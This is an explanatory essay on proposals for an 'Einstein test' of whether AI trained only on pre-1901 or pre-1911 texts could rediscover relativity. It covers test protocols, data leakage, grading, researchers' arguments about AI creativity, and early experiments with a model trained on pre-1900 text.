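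The 1901 version requires less work than the 1911 version but arguably a bolder idea. A machine with a 1911 knowledge cutoff could draw on Einstein's equivalence principle and his example of giving up a basic notion like absolute time. With a 1901 cutoff it would have neither, and the best physicists of the day believed the ether was real. If it also had to produce light quanta, the theory of Brownian motion and E = mc², the task would be much broader, though each piece is shorter than general relativity. The 1901 answer is also harder to recognize, because a machine could write down every equation of special relativity and, like Larmor, still believe in the ether.

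## How a fair test would be run and scored

The most developed design for an Einstein test comes from outside Google DeepMind. In January 2025, the month Hassabis's first public question about relativity appeared, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) proposed one in *The Einstein Test* as a test for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human intelligence in every domain. Computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone later joined David Benrimoh, who works in psychiatry at McGill University, and his two colleagues for a two-page revision, published in Communications of the ACM in May 2026. In the revision, also titled *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that others had similar ideas and cite a 2025 interview with Hassabis in Time. Neither paper reports results, and both leave the technical details to a committee of historians, AI researchers and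 scientists.

### The protocol

Put together, the two versions give this procedure:

1. The developers submit the system's architecture (the design of the network) and its training procedure. They do not yet know which discovery they will face, so they cannot tune the system for it.
2. The committee chooses a historical breakthrough.
3. The committee assembles a dataset of everything known before the breakthrough and checks that nothing later has slipped in. The system trains on this material and can return to it during the test.
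4. The committee poses problems that scientists of the time had not solved, in words that do not point to the solution.
5. A separate team of people acts as the system's research assistant. If the system asks for an experiment, the team supplies the result, provided that scientists of the period could have done the experiment. Otherwise the system has to invent a way of doing it.
6. The system works until it announces a solution or gives up. If it insists on a wrong answer, it fails.
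7. Experts compare the answer with the historical discovery. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the original or goes beyond it.

Two theories are formally equivalent if each can be translated into the other, however different they look. For example, Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger formulated quantum mechanics using different mathematics in 1925 and 1926, and physicists soon showed that the two versions were equivalent.

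Hassabis's version fails the first two steps because he has publicly named the target. Choosing the discovery in secret would help only somewhat, because physics has few discoveries of this rank and a developer could prepare for most of them.

The 2026 paper differs in length from the 2025 paper, and it also drops superintelligence and presents the test as a measure of whether AI can produce transformative science. The 2025 paper kept to physics and mathematics, where experts can prove equivalence, but the 2026 paper gives both evolution and relativity as examples of such breakthroughs. It is hard to see what formal equivalence to Darwin's theory would be.

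They also moved to pass or fail. The 2025 version allowed for partial credit, such as a score for how closely the machine predicts an orbit. That would have been risky for general relativity, because a machine with either of Hassabis's cutoffs could get full marks for the orbit by copying a formula that the German schoolteacher Paul Gerber published in 1898. The formula gives Mercury's 43 arcseconds, but Gerber reached it through an argument about the speed of gravity that physicists later rejected.

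The 2025 version said that the machine should have no impression that its question had a definite answer, so that it could conclude that there was none. The 2026 revision omits this good safeguard.

### Asking the question without giving the answer

A machine that has read everything printed before 1901 still needs to be told what to work on. Benrimoh and colleagues want historians to find the questions that occupied the discoverers before they knew what they would discover. There are many such questions for special relativity. Kelvin (1901), the most eminent British physicist of the day, described two "clouds" over the theory of heat and light. The first was the question of how the Earth could move through the ether, which he took to be an elastic solid. He gave the lecture in April 1900 but published it in July 1901, so a cutoff of "physics up to 1901" must also specify the month.

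A committee that picks Kelvin's question out of thousands of old papers is using hindsight that Kelvin didn't have. The table lists the openings in order, from the most neutral to one that reveals nearly the whole answer.

| Opening question | What the machine learns from it |
|---|---|
| What, if anything, is unsatisfactory in present-day physics? | Nothing, including where to look |
| How can the Earth move through the ether? | Which problem matters, with the ether taken for granted |
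| Why is the current the same whether the magnet or the wire moves, when the theory gives two different causes? | That this mismatch needs explaining |
| Why does time pass more slowly for a moving clock? | That the slowing is real and concerns time itself |
| If all observers measure the same speed for light, must they agree on which events are simultaneous? | The light postulate, and which assumption to give up |

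Once asked the last question, the machine would need little more than the algebra of the light clock. Kelvin's question is fair, but it assumes an ether, which may mislead the machine.

The authors' own example is close to the fourth row. In both versions they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, or the behavior of light and electromagnetic waves. But nobody had observed time dilation by 1905. Herbert Ives and G. R. Stilwell first measured it directly in 1938, in the light of fast-moving hydrogen. The nearest thing in print by 1901 was Larmor's calculation about orbiting electrons, from which he concluded nothing about time. Asking a machine to explain time dilation therefore tells it something that physicists of the period did not know, which breaks the authors' rule that the question must not presuppose the form of the solution. The hint gives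 away only part of the answer, though, because a machine could keep the ether and reply that motion through it slows every process.

The third row is harder to judge. Norton's chapter *Einstein's Special Theory of Relativity and the Problems in the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, which the 2025 paper cites for Einstein's motives, calls his reflection on the magnet and the conductor the decisive moment. Einstein later recalled that he had found it "unbearable" to treat them as two different cases. The paper's rule allows this question because Einstein had it before he had the answer. Yet other physicists knew the same facts and were not troubled by them, so an examiner who asks it gives the machine Einstein's judgment about what needed explaining. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face whose 2025 essay the revised paper also cites, argues that breakthroughs come from asking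 new questions rather than answering known ones. If he is right, an examiner who supplies any good opening question does some of the machine's work for it.

Whether something is a hint also depends on the cutoff. 张 reports that the independent researcher Michael Hla gave Einstein's elevator thought experiment, a version of the accelerating box, to a model trained on text from before 1900. Einstein had the underlying idea in 1907, so it was a large hint for that model, but a machine with a 1911 cutoff could have already read about it.

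In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha doubts that a fair question exists, because he thinks scientists of the time could not have given a language model any comprehensible prompt that would have led it to special relativity. This seems too strong, since Lorentz and Poincaré got most of the way by working on clearly stated problems. When Panchekha tested a modern model on disguised planetary data, he published his prompt and pointed out the hints in it, and an examiner could usefully do the same. The examiner could also give each question in the table, starting at the top, to fresh copies of the same model. The first question at which a copy succeeds would be more informative than a single pass or fail.

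### How a machine could pass without making the discovery

The obvious danger is leakage, in which information from after the cutoff reaches the model. Hacker News commenters in the same discussion as eqmvii listed misfiled documents, footnotes, annotations and metadata as possible routes. For example, an 1895 paper by Lorentz, scanned from a modern collected edition, might include an editor's note about Einstein. 张 reports that a model meant to know nothing after 1930 sometimes correctly answered questions about the 1950s. Benrimoh and colleagues admit that keeping the dataset clean would be a significant challenge and recommend careful scrutiny. The examiner could also ask the trained model about later events that nobody could deduce, such as who won an election in 1920. Reliably correct answers would show that the model had seen later text, although a model that fails these questions may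 still have seen some later physics.

Another kind of leakage would remain even if every document were dated correctly. In the Hacker News discussion, the writer gwern pointed out that people may have preserved, printed and scanned certain old documents because they turned out to be on the right track towards relativity. Voigt's neglected 1887 paper is a good example, since historians now look it up. If an archive contains Voigt's paper but has lost a hundred forgotten ether theories, the machine gets a hint about which ideas succeeded. The remedy is to include the failed theories that survive as well.

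A machine could also be lucky. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. If the chance of stumbling on the right idea in one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent run has a 0.001 chance of producing the right answer, a thousand runs have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. A physicist who then picks it out of the thousand answers has done the hardest part, using their existing knowledge of relativity. The paper's stopping rule gives some protection because the machine must commit itself to an answer. But neither version of the test limits the number of runs, so the committee would have to fix that number in advance and report every run.

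The scoring rule has a weakness that is particularly serious for special relativity. In the paper's example, the dataset runs up to Einstein's publication in 1905, so it would include Lorentz's 1904 paper and possibly Poincaré's note of June 1905. A machine could copy the equations from either, keep the ether and make the same predictions as Einstein. A grader who looked only for formal equivalence might well pass it. Hassabis's cutoff of 1901 removes both papers but leaves Larmor's work.

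The grader therefore has to check how the machine interprets the equations. Einstein wrote that his theory would make the ether "superfluous", and a few questions would show whether the machine agrees. If they are asked after the machine has committed to an answer, they can't help it find one. The grader could ask which clock is really running slow when two travelers pass each other, each carrying a clock. Lorentz would say the one moving faster through the ether, but in special relativity the question has no answer, because each traveler is equally entitled to call the other's clock slow. The grader could also ask whether a moving clock must slow down if unknown forces hold it together. Norton explains that Lorentz had to assume that such forces change with motion just as electric forces do. In Einstein's theory this follows from the fact that all forces act in the same space and time.

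In *The Einstein Test*, the pseudonymous critic novawritesforall objects that even a perfect match cannot show how the machine reached its answer, and that a lookup table containing general relativity would pass. But somebody would have to put general relativity into the table, so this is mostly the problem of leakage again. The critic also asks whether a machine that merely found mathematics to fit the anomalies would have understood anything. Follow-up questions and a full record of the machine's work would help answer this, though they would not convince someone who thinks behavior can never be evidence of understanding.

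### How a capable machine could fail

Under the paper's stopping rule, Einstein would have failed as soon as he insisted that his field equations of 1913 were correct. He could have failed the earlier test too. By the end of 1901 he was writing confidently of a "capital paper" on the electrodynamics of moving bodies, according to Norton, but he still had years of work on emission theories ahead of him. It would be fairer to let the machine withdraw and revise its answers until its time or computing budget runs out. The examiner should not tell it whether an answer is right, because every rejection would be a clue.

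A machine might also fail because it had too little text to learn from, since modern language models train on far more than survives from before 1901. Benrimoh and colleagues do not treat failure as conclusive, because a system that failed for this reason could still make great discoveries with today's data. They also note that people become experts on a small fraction of the text that an AI needs, which suggests that the brain's design matters more than the amount of data. They therefore expect at least some future superintelligent systems to pass when trained only on old data. That is a reasonable guess, but it does not help interpret a failure by a present-day language model, which may not have learned to reason well from so little text.

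People also learn from their senses and from one another, so the authors would allow a machine to have a body, real or simulated sensory data, or even a simulated childhood, and they would allow teams of AIs. Each of these brings back the risk of leakage. A programmer who builds a simulated world has to decide how things moving at high speed behave in it, and a simulation that used the correct physics would contain relativity.

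A similar difficulty arises when the machine needs experimental evidence. If it settled on an emission theory, in which light takes on the speed of its source, it would be wrong, but it could find out by asking for the right observations. In 1913 the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter argued against such theories from the regular orbits of double stars, and astronomers could have made the necessary observations by 1901. Under the protocol, the human team should supply them on request. It should refuse to supply the 1938 measurement of time dilation unless the machine can explain how to make it with the equipment of 1901. In 2025 the authors also proposed letting the team refuse any experiment that cost far more than those behind the original discovery.

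Neither version covers old experiments that gave wrong results. In 1906 Walter Kaufmann reported measurements of fast electrons that seemed to contradict Einstein's theory, and years passed before better measurements supported it. If the machine requests this experiment, the team has to choose between Kaufmann's numbers, which might lead it to abandon the right theory, and modern numbers, which Einstein did not have.

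Finally, the grader may reject a correct answer. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that a Yale-led team rechecked 250 answers that six physics benchmarks had counted as wrong. Only 12 contained a real physics error by the AI. Most of the problems were in the questions, reference answers and grading, and after corrections the scores of leading models rose from as low as 30% to as high as 94%. A new theory in unfamiliar notation would be much harder to grade than these questions, which had short, known answers, so the committee would need physicists with time to work through it.

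### One discovery or several

A single rediscovery might show only a narrow talent. Maxwell's equations already have the symmetry that special relativity extends to the rest of physics, and a system built to look for symmetries might find it there but be useless at explaining Brownian motion, let alone anything in biology. In 2025 Benrimoh and colleagues called one success remarkable and "5 or 10" extraordinary. They considered a pass strong evidence that machine superintelligence was possible, and expected a machine with 5 or 10 successes to be very useful even if it never became superintelligent. In 2026 they left the number to the committee. An earlier proposal, *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (Yin, 2024), uses seven tests from different fields.

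More targets also protect against luck. If each success had a one-in-ten chance of being a fluke, and the flukes were independent, five flukes in a row would happen once in 100,000 times. More targets offer less protection against leakage, because one badly dated archive could spoil all five results. Several targets also require several cutoffs. To avoid the cost of training a new model for each cutoff, the committee could train one model on text up to the earliest cutoff, test it, then add later text and test it again.

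### From rediscovery to new discovery

The 2025 plan has a retrospective test, in which the machine looks for something people already know, and a prospective test, in which it looks for something nobody knows. Teams would first compete on historical discoveries, for which scientists would propose datasets, opening problems, limits on time and computing, and standards of success. The committee would then have the winning systems trained on all current knowledge and give them unsolved problems, beginning with mathematics and physics, where experts can check the answers. Medical and political problems, which may have more than one good solution, would come later. In the simpler 2026 version, the machine gets everything now known and has to produce a breakthrough in a chosen field.

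A prospective test largely removes the problem of leakage. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) points out that a model cannot simply pull a truly novel prediction from its training data, and that an experiment can then confirm the prediction objectively. But the examiners have no known answer to compare with the model's. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but physicists may have to wait for evidence to test a theory of nature, as they did until 1919 for a measurement of the bending of starlight predicted by general relativity. Failure is also weaker evidence against the model, because the problem may have no solution within reach.

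The authors expect success with old discoveries to predict success with new ones. That is plausible but uncertain, because the system in the second phase would share only its design with the one that passed the first. It would have learned from different text, and far more of it.

Another option is to test a model on findings that researchers have made but not yet published. Benrimoh and colleagues mention an example in which an AI system, given only introductory information, proposed a hypothesis about how genes move between bacteria that matched researchers' unpublished findings. The examiner has an answer to check against, and the model is unlikely to have read it, provided that the researchers' earlier papers did not reveal it. But the test can only be as deep as the unpublished results available, which are unlikely to include anything comparable to general relativity.

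## Why Hassabis and others say current models would fail

Hassabis expects today's systems to fail mainly because they solve problems people give them but do not come up with important problems of their own. He makes this case most fully in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with his Google colleague James Manyika in the journal Daedalus. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann made in 1859. Solving a problem like that would be impressive, Hassabis says, but coming up with one would be much harder, because "asking the right question is the hardest part of science."

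VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof goes far beyond the Olympiad problems Hassabis used to measure what AI could solve. It does not contradict him, though, because Riemann had posed the question.

### Move 37 and the invention of Go

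Hassabis often explains the difference using AlphaGo. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the program played move 37, a move so unusual that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many to search exhaustively. AlphaGo's developers first trained a neural network on human games to pick out plausible moves. The program then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and the training strengthened whatever led to wins. During a match, it searched only the most promising lines of play. AlphaGo chose move 37 because its search, guided by what it had learned from self-play, rated the move as more likely to win. It was not imitating human play, since the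 network trained on human games estimated only about a one-in-10,000 chance that a human would choose that move.

*Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) traces Hassabis's three levels of creativity to a talk he gave at MIT in 2023. Interpolation produces something between known examples, such as one more picture of a cat. Extrapolation goes beyond the examples, as AlphaGo's move 37 did. Invention creates something of a new kind, and Hassabis's standard for it is a game as deep and elegant as Go. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, uses the word "creative" more freely. He told MIT Technology Review that move 37 was creative because it fell outside the way people had learned to play over thousands of years. He and Hassabis seem to agree about what AlphaGo did but disagree about how much credit it deserves.

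On this scale, a physicist in 1901 who solved Maxwell's equations for a new arrangement of charges would be interpolating. Larmor's equations for moving matter might count as extrapolation, and Einstein's decision to treat every observer's time as equally real would be invention. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) discusses a version of the test with a 1905 cutoff and presents a similar objection, that language models recombine what they have read, whereas special relativity required physicists to abandon existing concepts. Jeannot leaves open whether current systems could do this, but sees little reason for confidence.

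The difference between recombining ideas and abandoning them is less clear than it looks. Poincaré had written about a "principle of relative motion" in 1900, and the ether theory already made the speed of light independent of its source's motion. Einstein combined these two ideas and gave up absolute time so that both could be true. Poincaré had already questioned absolute time too, in a paper of 1898. A machine that was very good at recombining ideas might therefore come close to special relativity.

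The comparison with Go is imperfect because inventing a game has no right answer, while a physical theory must be consistent and agree with measurements, which gives a machine a target. Computers have also invented games, including Yavalath, which Cameron Browne's program Ludi created in 2007 and a small publisher later sold, although few people would rank it with Go. Ludi could do this because it played its candidate games against itself and scored them by criteria that Browne had chosen.

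Hassabis gives a more precise reason for expecting failure when he explains how his company chooses scientific problems. A problem suits today's AI if it involves a vast number of combinations, has enough data or a simulator to learn from, and has a clear objective to maximize. Go and protein folding meet all three conditions. Relativity fits the third condition poorly. Lorentz's theory and Einstein's fitted the known data about equally well, so a score based on predictions alone would not have led a machine to choose Einstein's.

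### Memory, planning and consistency

The Daedalus conversation includes another version of the test, with a cutoff of 1910 and general relativity as the target. Hassabis says there that current models have problems with reasoning, memory and consistency, and that developers would need to solve all of them before a system could pass. In India in February 2026, he also named long-term planning as a weakness.

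Memory matters because Einstein spent years finding out what did not work. A machine that started every session with the same parameters could keep notes, as Einstein did in his Zurich notebook, but notes are a poor substitute for skill. The literature of 1911 explained tensor calculus but contained very few applications of it to physics, so the machine would have to improve through practice. In an interview that Sina published in Chinese in June 2026, Hassabis compared this kind of learning, which current models lack, to what the brain does during sleep, when it replays the day's events and fits them into what it already knows. He considered it wasteful to put everything into a model's context window, the text it can take in at once, because only a small part is worth keeping.

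Long-term planning would matter most for general relativity. The machine would have to keep working on one idea through stages when its theory looked worse than Newton's, as Einstein did for eight years. He spent most of his years on special relativity trying approaches that failed, so a machine with a 1901 cutoff would mainly need to recognize when to abandon an approach.

Hassabis uses "consistency" to mean that a model able to solve an Olympiad problem should not get elementary math wrong when someone words the question differently. Rare mistakes can ruin a long derivation. If a machine gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 500 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Algebra software can catch calculation errors, but not a contradiction such as rejecting absolute time on one page and assuming it on the next. Still, inconsistency is a better reason to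 deny that a system is AGI than to deny that it could find relativity. Einstein completed general relativity even though he and Grossmann had made a mistake about weak gravity that delayed them by nearly three years.

Hassabis thinks AI systems could, in principle, overcome these limits. "Intuition is not magic," he tells Manyika. He regards it as knowledge that people pick up through experience and cannot put into words, and he thinks an AI system could eventually model it. He also points to the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. He calls it an open question whether larger versions of today's models will be enough, and would not be surprised if AGI needed a few more breakthroughs as important as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Axios reported that by May 2026 he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path.

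The argument from the brain shows that some physical system can discover relativity, but not that a system can do so after learning mostly from text. One of Hassabis's researchers argues that such a system cannot.

### Zahavy's missing jump

Tom Zahavy, who worked on Google DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, bases his argument on a diagram that Einstein drew in a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. A line at the bottom, E, stands for sense experience. A curve rises from it to A, a system of axioms. Lines lead down from A to S, the theorems that follow from the axioms, which the scientist checks against experience. The steps from A to S are logical, but Einstein thought no logical path led from E to A, the step Zahavy calls the jump.

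To describe the jump, he uses three kinds of inference that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Each starts from two of three things (a rule, a case and a result) and infers the remaining one. The discovery of Neptune makes a convenient example:

- **Rule:** a planet pulls its neighbors off their expected paths.
- **Case:** an unseen planet lies beyond Uranus.
- **Result:** Uranus strays from its expected path.

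| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | Result | Knowing about the hidden planet, an astronomer predicts that Uranus will stray |
| Induction | Many cases and results | Rule | After seeing many planets stray near other planets, an astronomer infers the general rule |
| Abduction | Rule and a surprising result | Case | Seeing Uranus stray, an astronomer proposes a hidden planet |

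Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used abduction to predict Neptune, and observers found it close to where he had said it would be. He later applied the same reasoning to Mercury's orbit and wrongly predicted a planet near the Sun, which astronomers named Vulcan.

Zahavy thinks that AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, so he grants that a modern language model given Einstein's physical assumptions from 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity and calculate Mercury's orbit. It could also find and remove Einstein's mistaken assumption about static gravity. It might even detect that Maxwell's constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time, much as it detects a bug in a program. But he argues that it could not supply the new assumptions. Deduction has to start from them, and for general relativity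 there was too little data to get them by induction. They would have to come from abduction, and he says language models lack the mechanism for it.

This is too strong as a general claim about abduction. When language models work out which bug caused an error message, they make the same kind of inference as Le Verrier. Zahavy himself says that the ARC puzzles, in which a solver has to infer a hidden rule from two to five pairs of colored grids, require an abductive leap. Le Verrier, however, kept Newton's law and added a missing object, whereas Einstein had to replace the law. Zahavy's definition of abduction covers both kinds of inference, but success at finding missing objects is little evidence of an ability to invent new laws. His argument is really about new laws, particularly those that come from imagining a physical situation.

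### Was there too little data?

Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. Experiments had shown that different bodies fall at the same rate to within about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, where the unexplained shift of 43 arcseconds per century was less than a ten-millionth of the angle Mercury travels in that time. Zahavy argues that a system designed to reduce its prediction errors would have had errors close to zero, so nothing would have driven it to rebuild physics.

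That depends on how the system measures error. The 43-arcsecond mismatch was tiny compared with the orbit, but astronomers knew it to within a few arcseconds. A system that took this uncertainty into account would treat Mercury as a serious failure of the theory. Zahavy answers that scientists blamed a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, rather than the theory. But by 1908 eclipse photographs had largely ruled Vulcan out, and astronomers favored another explanation, a cloud of dust near the Sun, which the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger had proposed in 1906. A machine might well have accepted that explanation and kept the theory.

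The argument also applies much less to the 1901 version of the test, because the failed searches for motion through the ether would give the machine a clear discrepancy to work on.

Zahavy's main target is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2008 described discovery as a form of data compression. In this view, a scientist looks for a short program that reproduces the observations, and the joy of discovery comes from how quickly the description gets shorter. A standard way to compare theories on these terms is to add two lengths:

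total length = length of the theory + length of the data when described using the theory

The better a theory predicts the data, the less of the data has to be recorded separately. If only Mercury's orbit has to be explained, adding the hypothetical planet Vulcan to Newton's theory does well by this measure. It takes seven numbers, one for Vulcan's mass and six for its orbit, while general relativity requires a whole branch of mathematics. Zahavy therefore suspects that a machine built to compress data would have patched Newton's theory.

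The comparison changes if the data include the rest of physics. Newton's theory needs the separate assumption that the mass resisting acceleration equals the mass on which gravity acts. It also conflicts with special relativity, so anyone who uses both needs extra rules about when to apply each. General relativity removes that assumption and the conflict without adding an adjustable number. It could therefore give the shorter description even before anyone measured the bending of starlight.

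Zahavy considers a version of this reply and objects that the simplicity was visible only afterwards. Einstein worked through complicated equations that he later abandoned, and a machine that accepted only immediate improvements would not have pursued them. This is a good objection to that kind of search, but many search methods accept temporary losses, and the objection doesn't apply to using compression to judge finished theories. Schmidhuber's view seems to explain fairly well why general relativity is the better theory, but it seems much weaker as an account of how anyone could find it.

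### Would a world model help?

Zahavy thinks Einstein made the jump by imagining what a person in an accelerating box would feel and recognizing it as gravity. A language model is trained on text about falling but has no experience of it, so Zahavy calls it "structurally incapable" of the jump. His remedy is a world model, an AI system that predicts how an environment will change. He does not think Google's video generator Veo is enough, since it shows an apple falling only because unsupported objects usually fall in its training videos. He has more hope for successors to Genie, a Google DeepMind system that generates environments in which a user can act, because a machine could cut an elevator's cable in such an environment and see what happens.

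This argument probably overstates the role of sensation. Newton had already shown, in a corollary in his 1687 *Principia*, that bodies undergoing the same acceleration in the same direction move relative to one another as if they were not accelerating. A language model could learn from this that objects in a freely falling laboratory behave as they would without gravity. Einstein's new step was to extend the idea from moving objects to all of physics, including light, whose bending nobody has ever felt.

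A simulator would not take that step for the machine either. One trained on ordinary video would at best reproduce Newton's physics. It could show a ball, and even a ray of light, appearing to fall inside an accelerating box, but the machine would still have to conclude that real gravity bends light too. Such a simulator might even mislead the machine about special relativity, since all clocks seem to agree at everyday speeds.

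It is also unclear how many current systems Zahavy's argument covers. It may be limited to what models that learn only from text can do in principle, and many leading models now learn from more than text. Hassabis writes that his company built Gemini, for example, to work with images, audio and video as well as text from the beginning.

### Can generating and checking replace the jump?

Perhaps abduction needs no special mechanism, and a machine could get the same result by generating many hypotheses and checking each one. Suppose the machine had noticed the conflict between Maxwell and Newton, as Zahavy allows. It could list 20 assumptions that physicists shared in 1901 and try dropping each one, then each pair. That would make 210 cases (20 + 190), few enough to examine individually. If the list included "all observers share the same time", the machine would eventually try Einstein's solution.

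Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, propose a system in which, roughly, an AI would suggest provisional axioms, use mathematical software to derive their consequences, and revise the axioms when it met a contradiction. Contradictions would provide the error signal that Zahavy says was missing, even without new data.

The difficult part would be making the list of assumptions. Few physicists in 1901 wrote down that time is the same for everyone, because few thought of it as an assumption. Poincaré's 1898 paper would help if the machine could pick it out as important from thousands of others. General relativity would be harder still, because a machine that gave up flat space could replace it in endless ways.

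Shalyt and colleagues, at the Technion in Israel and MIT, think the main problem is choosing between ideas. "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space," they write. A good physicist can judge which ideas are likely to be useful, how much work they will take and whether they will lead to tests. AlphaGo learned to judge moves from a huge number of games, each with a clear winner. By contrast, physics has had few revolutions to learn from, and physicists have rarely written down how they chose what to work on.

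Generating and checking hypotheses could therefore substitute for abduction, but only if the machine could judge well which ones to check first. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could practice building theories with mathematical software, and that researchers could test the systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws. It is uncertain whether judgment acquired this way would carry over to real physics.

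### Good students and doubters

In his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf blames the way developers train and test models. He writes that he was a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, but was shocked to find during his PhD that he was a mediocre researcher. He found it very hard to question what he had learned. He thinks AI companies are producing the same kind of student, because they measure progress with difficult questions that already have clear answers. He expects this to produce "a country of yes-men on servers" rather than a country of Einsteins. Like Hassabis, he calls move 37 impressive but wants more. He considers it a straight-A answer to a question posed by the rules of Go, and says a breakthrough on Einstein's level would be more like inventing the rules.

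Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that in discovery and art, people usually want the most interesting result, not the most likely one. Shalyt and colleagues agree that training pulls models towards the consensus. Next-token prediction favors typical text, and post-training on human ratings removes much of what is still unusual. Revolutionary ideas look wrong to most experts at first, and someone has to hold on to them for years. Shalyt and colleagues would like AI systems to develop persistent "obsessions" of this kind.

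But a model that predicts text has to learn what dissenters write as well as what the majority writes. The literature before 1901 included Ernst Mach's 1883 attack on Newton's absolute space and time. Wolf gives Copernicus as an example of a thinker who went against all his training data, but Copernicus cited ancient authors who had believed that the Earth moves. Move 37 is also evidence against Wolf, since AlphaGo's training led it to a move that was very unlikely under its model of human play. Training can lead a system away from the consensus if developers can reward something better than human approval.

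Wolf would probably accept much of this. He says models will not produce revolutions until someone finds a way to reward them for questioning what they know, which criticizes current training rather than language models in general. One of his supporting claims, that language models had not created new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts, is out of date. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that Jeannot says nobody had thought to apply.

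### Physics history in reverse

Shalyt and colleagues also argue that the most prominent AI work in physics has moved in the opposite direction from human physics. In their outline, human physics began with predictions from patterns, such as the Mayan astronomers' forecasts. It then moved to formulas that fit the data without explaining them, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and finally to theories based on principles, such as relativity. Early AI programs such as BACON searched data for explicit equations. Later successes such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast predict very accurately but do not provide equations that a physicist could read.

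They sort discoveries into three rough categories. Category A covers new solutions, predictions and devices, B covers new equations and laws, and C covers new principles and mathematical frameworks. AI has produced results in A and B. Their table of examples has only a question mark for AI discoveries in C.

The reversed history is weak evidence about what AI can do. Shalyt and colleagues attribute the trend to human incentives and practical choices, and nobody designed AlphaFold to find principles. Language models also do not fit the trend very well, since they recently helped find explicit formulas for particle scattering, which the same table lists under category B.

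The lack of category C discoveries is better evidence, but it is current only to July 2026. That November, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a proposed quantum theory of gravity after extensive work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The theory could become a category C discovery if physicists accepted it and found that the model had contributed its central principle. VentureBeat describes the theory as unverified and contested.

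Shalyt and colleagues see no fundamental limit on AI's creativity. They also consider that physics may have run out of simple theories that people can test, in which case even a very capable AI would find nothing like relativity. They suggest Hassabis's 1911 test as one way to investigate this. If machines could rediscover old theories but not find comparable new ones, the problem might lie partly in physics.

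### What would count against each claim

These arguments cover different kinds of system, so different observations would refute them.

| Source | Claim | Applies to | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis and Manyika | AI does not yet pose important new questions | Systems of early 2026 | Experts adopt several conjectures that an AI chose by itself |
| Hassabis and Manyika | Passing requires better memory, reasoning and consistency | Systems of early 2026 | A model that still has these weaknesses passes |
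| Zahavy | Language models cannot make the jump to new axioms | Language models in principle, if they lack a world model | A text-only model with a clean 1911 cutoff extends the equivalence principle to light without a hint |
| Jeannot | Recombining old ideas may not be enough to abandon them | Language models in general, as an open question | A model with a clean 1901 cutoff gives up absolute time |
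| Wolf | Training for correct answers does not produce doubters | Current training methods | A model trained this way challenges an accepted belief, and experiments prove it right |
| Shalyt and colleagues | No AI has discovered a new principle or framework | The record up to July 2026 | Historians find an earlier case; a later one would show only that the gap has closed |

A single failure on the Einstein test would fit nearly all of these claims. An examiner could tell them apart by giving the machine one kind of help at a time. If it failed without help but derived general relativity when given the equivalence principle, it would have lacked the starting assumption, as Zahavy predicts. If it succeeded after its developers let it keep learning during the test, memory would have been the obstacle. And if the examiner found the right theory among thousands of ideas the machine had generated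 and discarded, it would have lacked the judgment that Shalyt and colleagues describe.

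## Experiments with models trained only on old texts

Machina Mirabilis, a project published by the independent researcher Michael Hla in spring 2026, is the closest anyone has come to running the Einstein test. Hla trained a language model called GPT-1900 on text from before 1900, described famous experimental puzzles to it and looked for quantum theory and relativity in its answers. The model mostly failed. It also did no better than guessing on hard school science questions, so its failure is poor evidence about stronger systems.

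Hla trained the model from scratch because nobody has a reliable way to remove knowledge from an existing one. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a modern model to answer as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned from later text. Relativity would be especially hard to remove because it has influenced most of what physicists have written about light and motion for a century.

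### How Hla built GPT-1900

GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters. It can handle 2,048 tokens at once, about three printed pages, and the question and answer have to share that space. One of Hla's model cards (short technical descriptions), *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists the stages of training:

1. Pretraining on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, which Hla filtered for anachronisms.
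2. Further pretraining on physics texts.
3. Fine-tuning, a form of post-training, on physics questions and answers.
4. Reinforcement learning, in which the model answered physics puzzles, a modern language model graded the answers, and training made the kinds of answer that scored well more likely.

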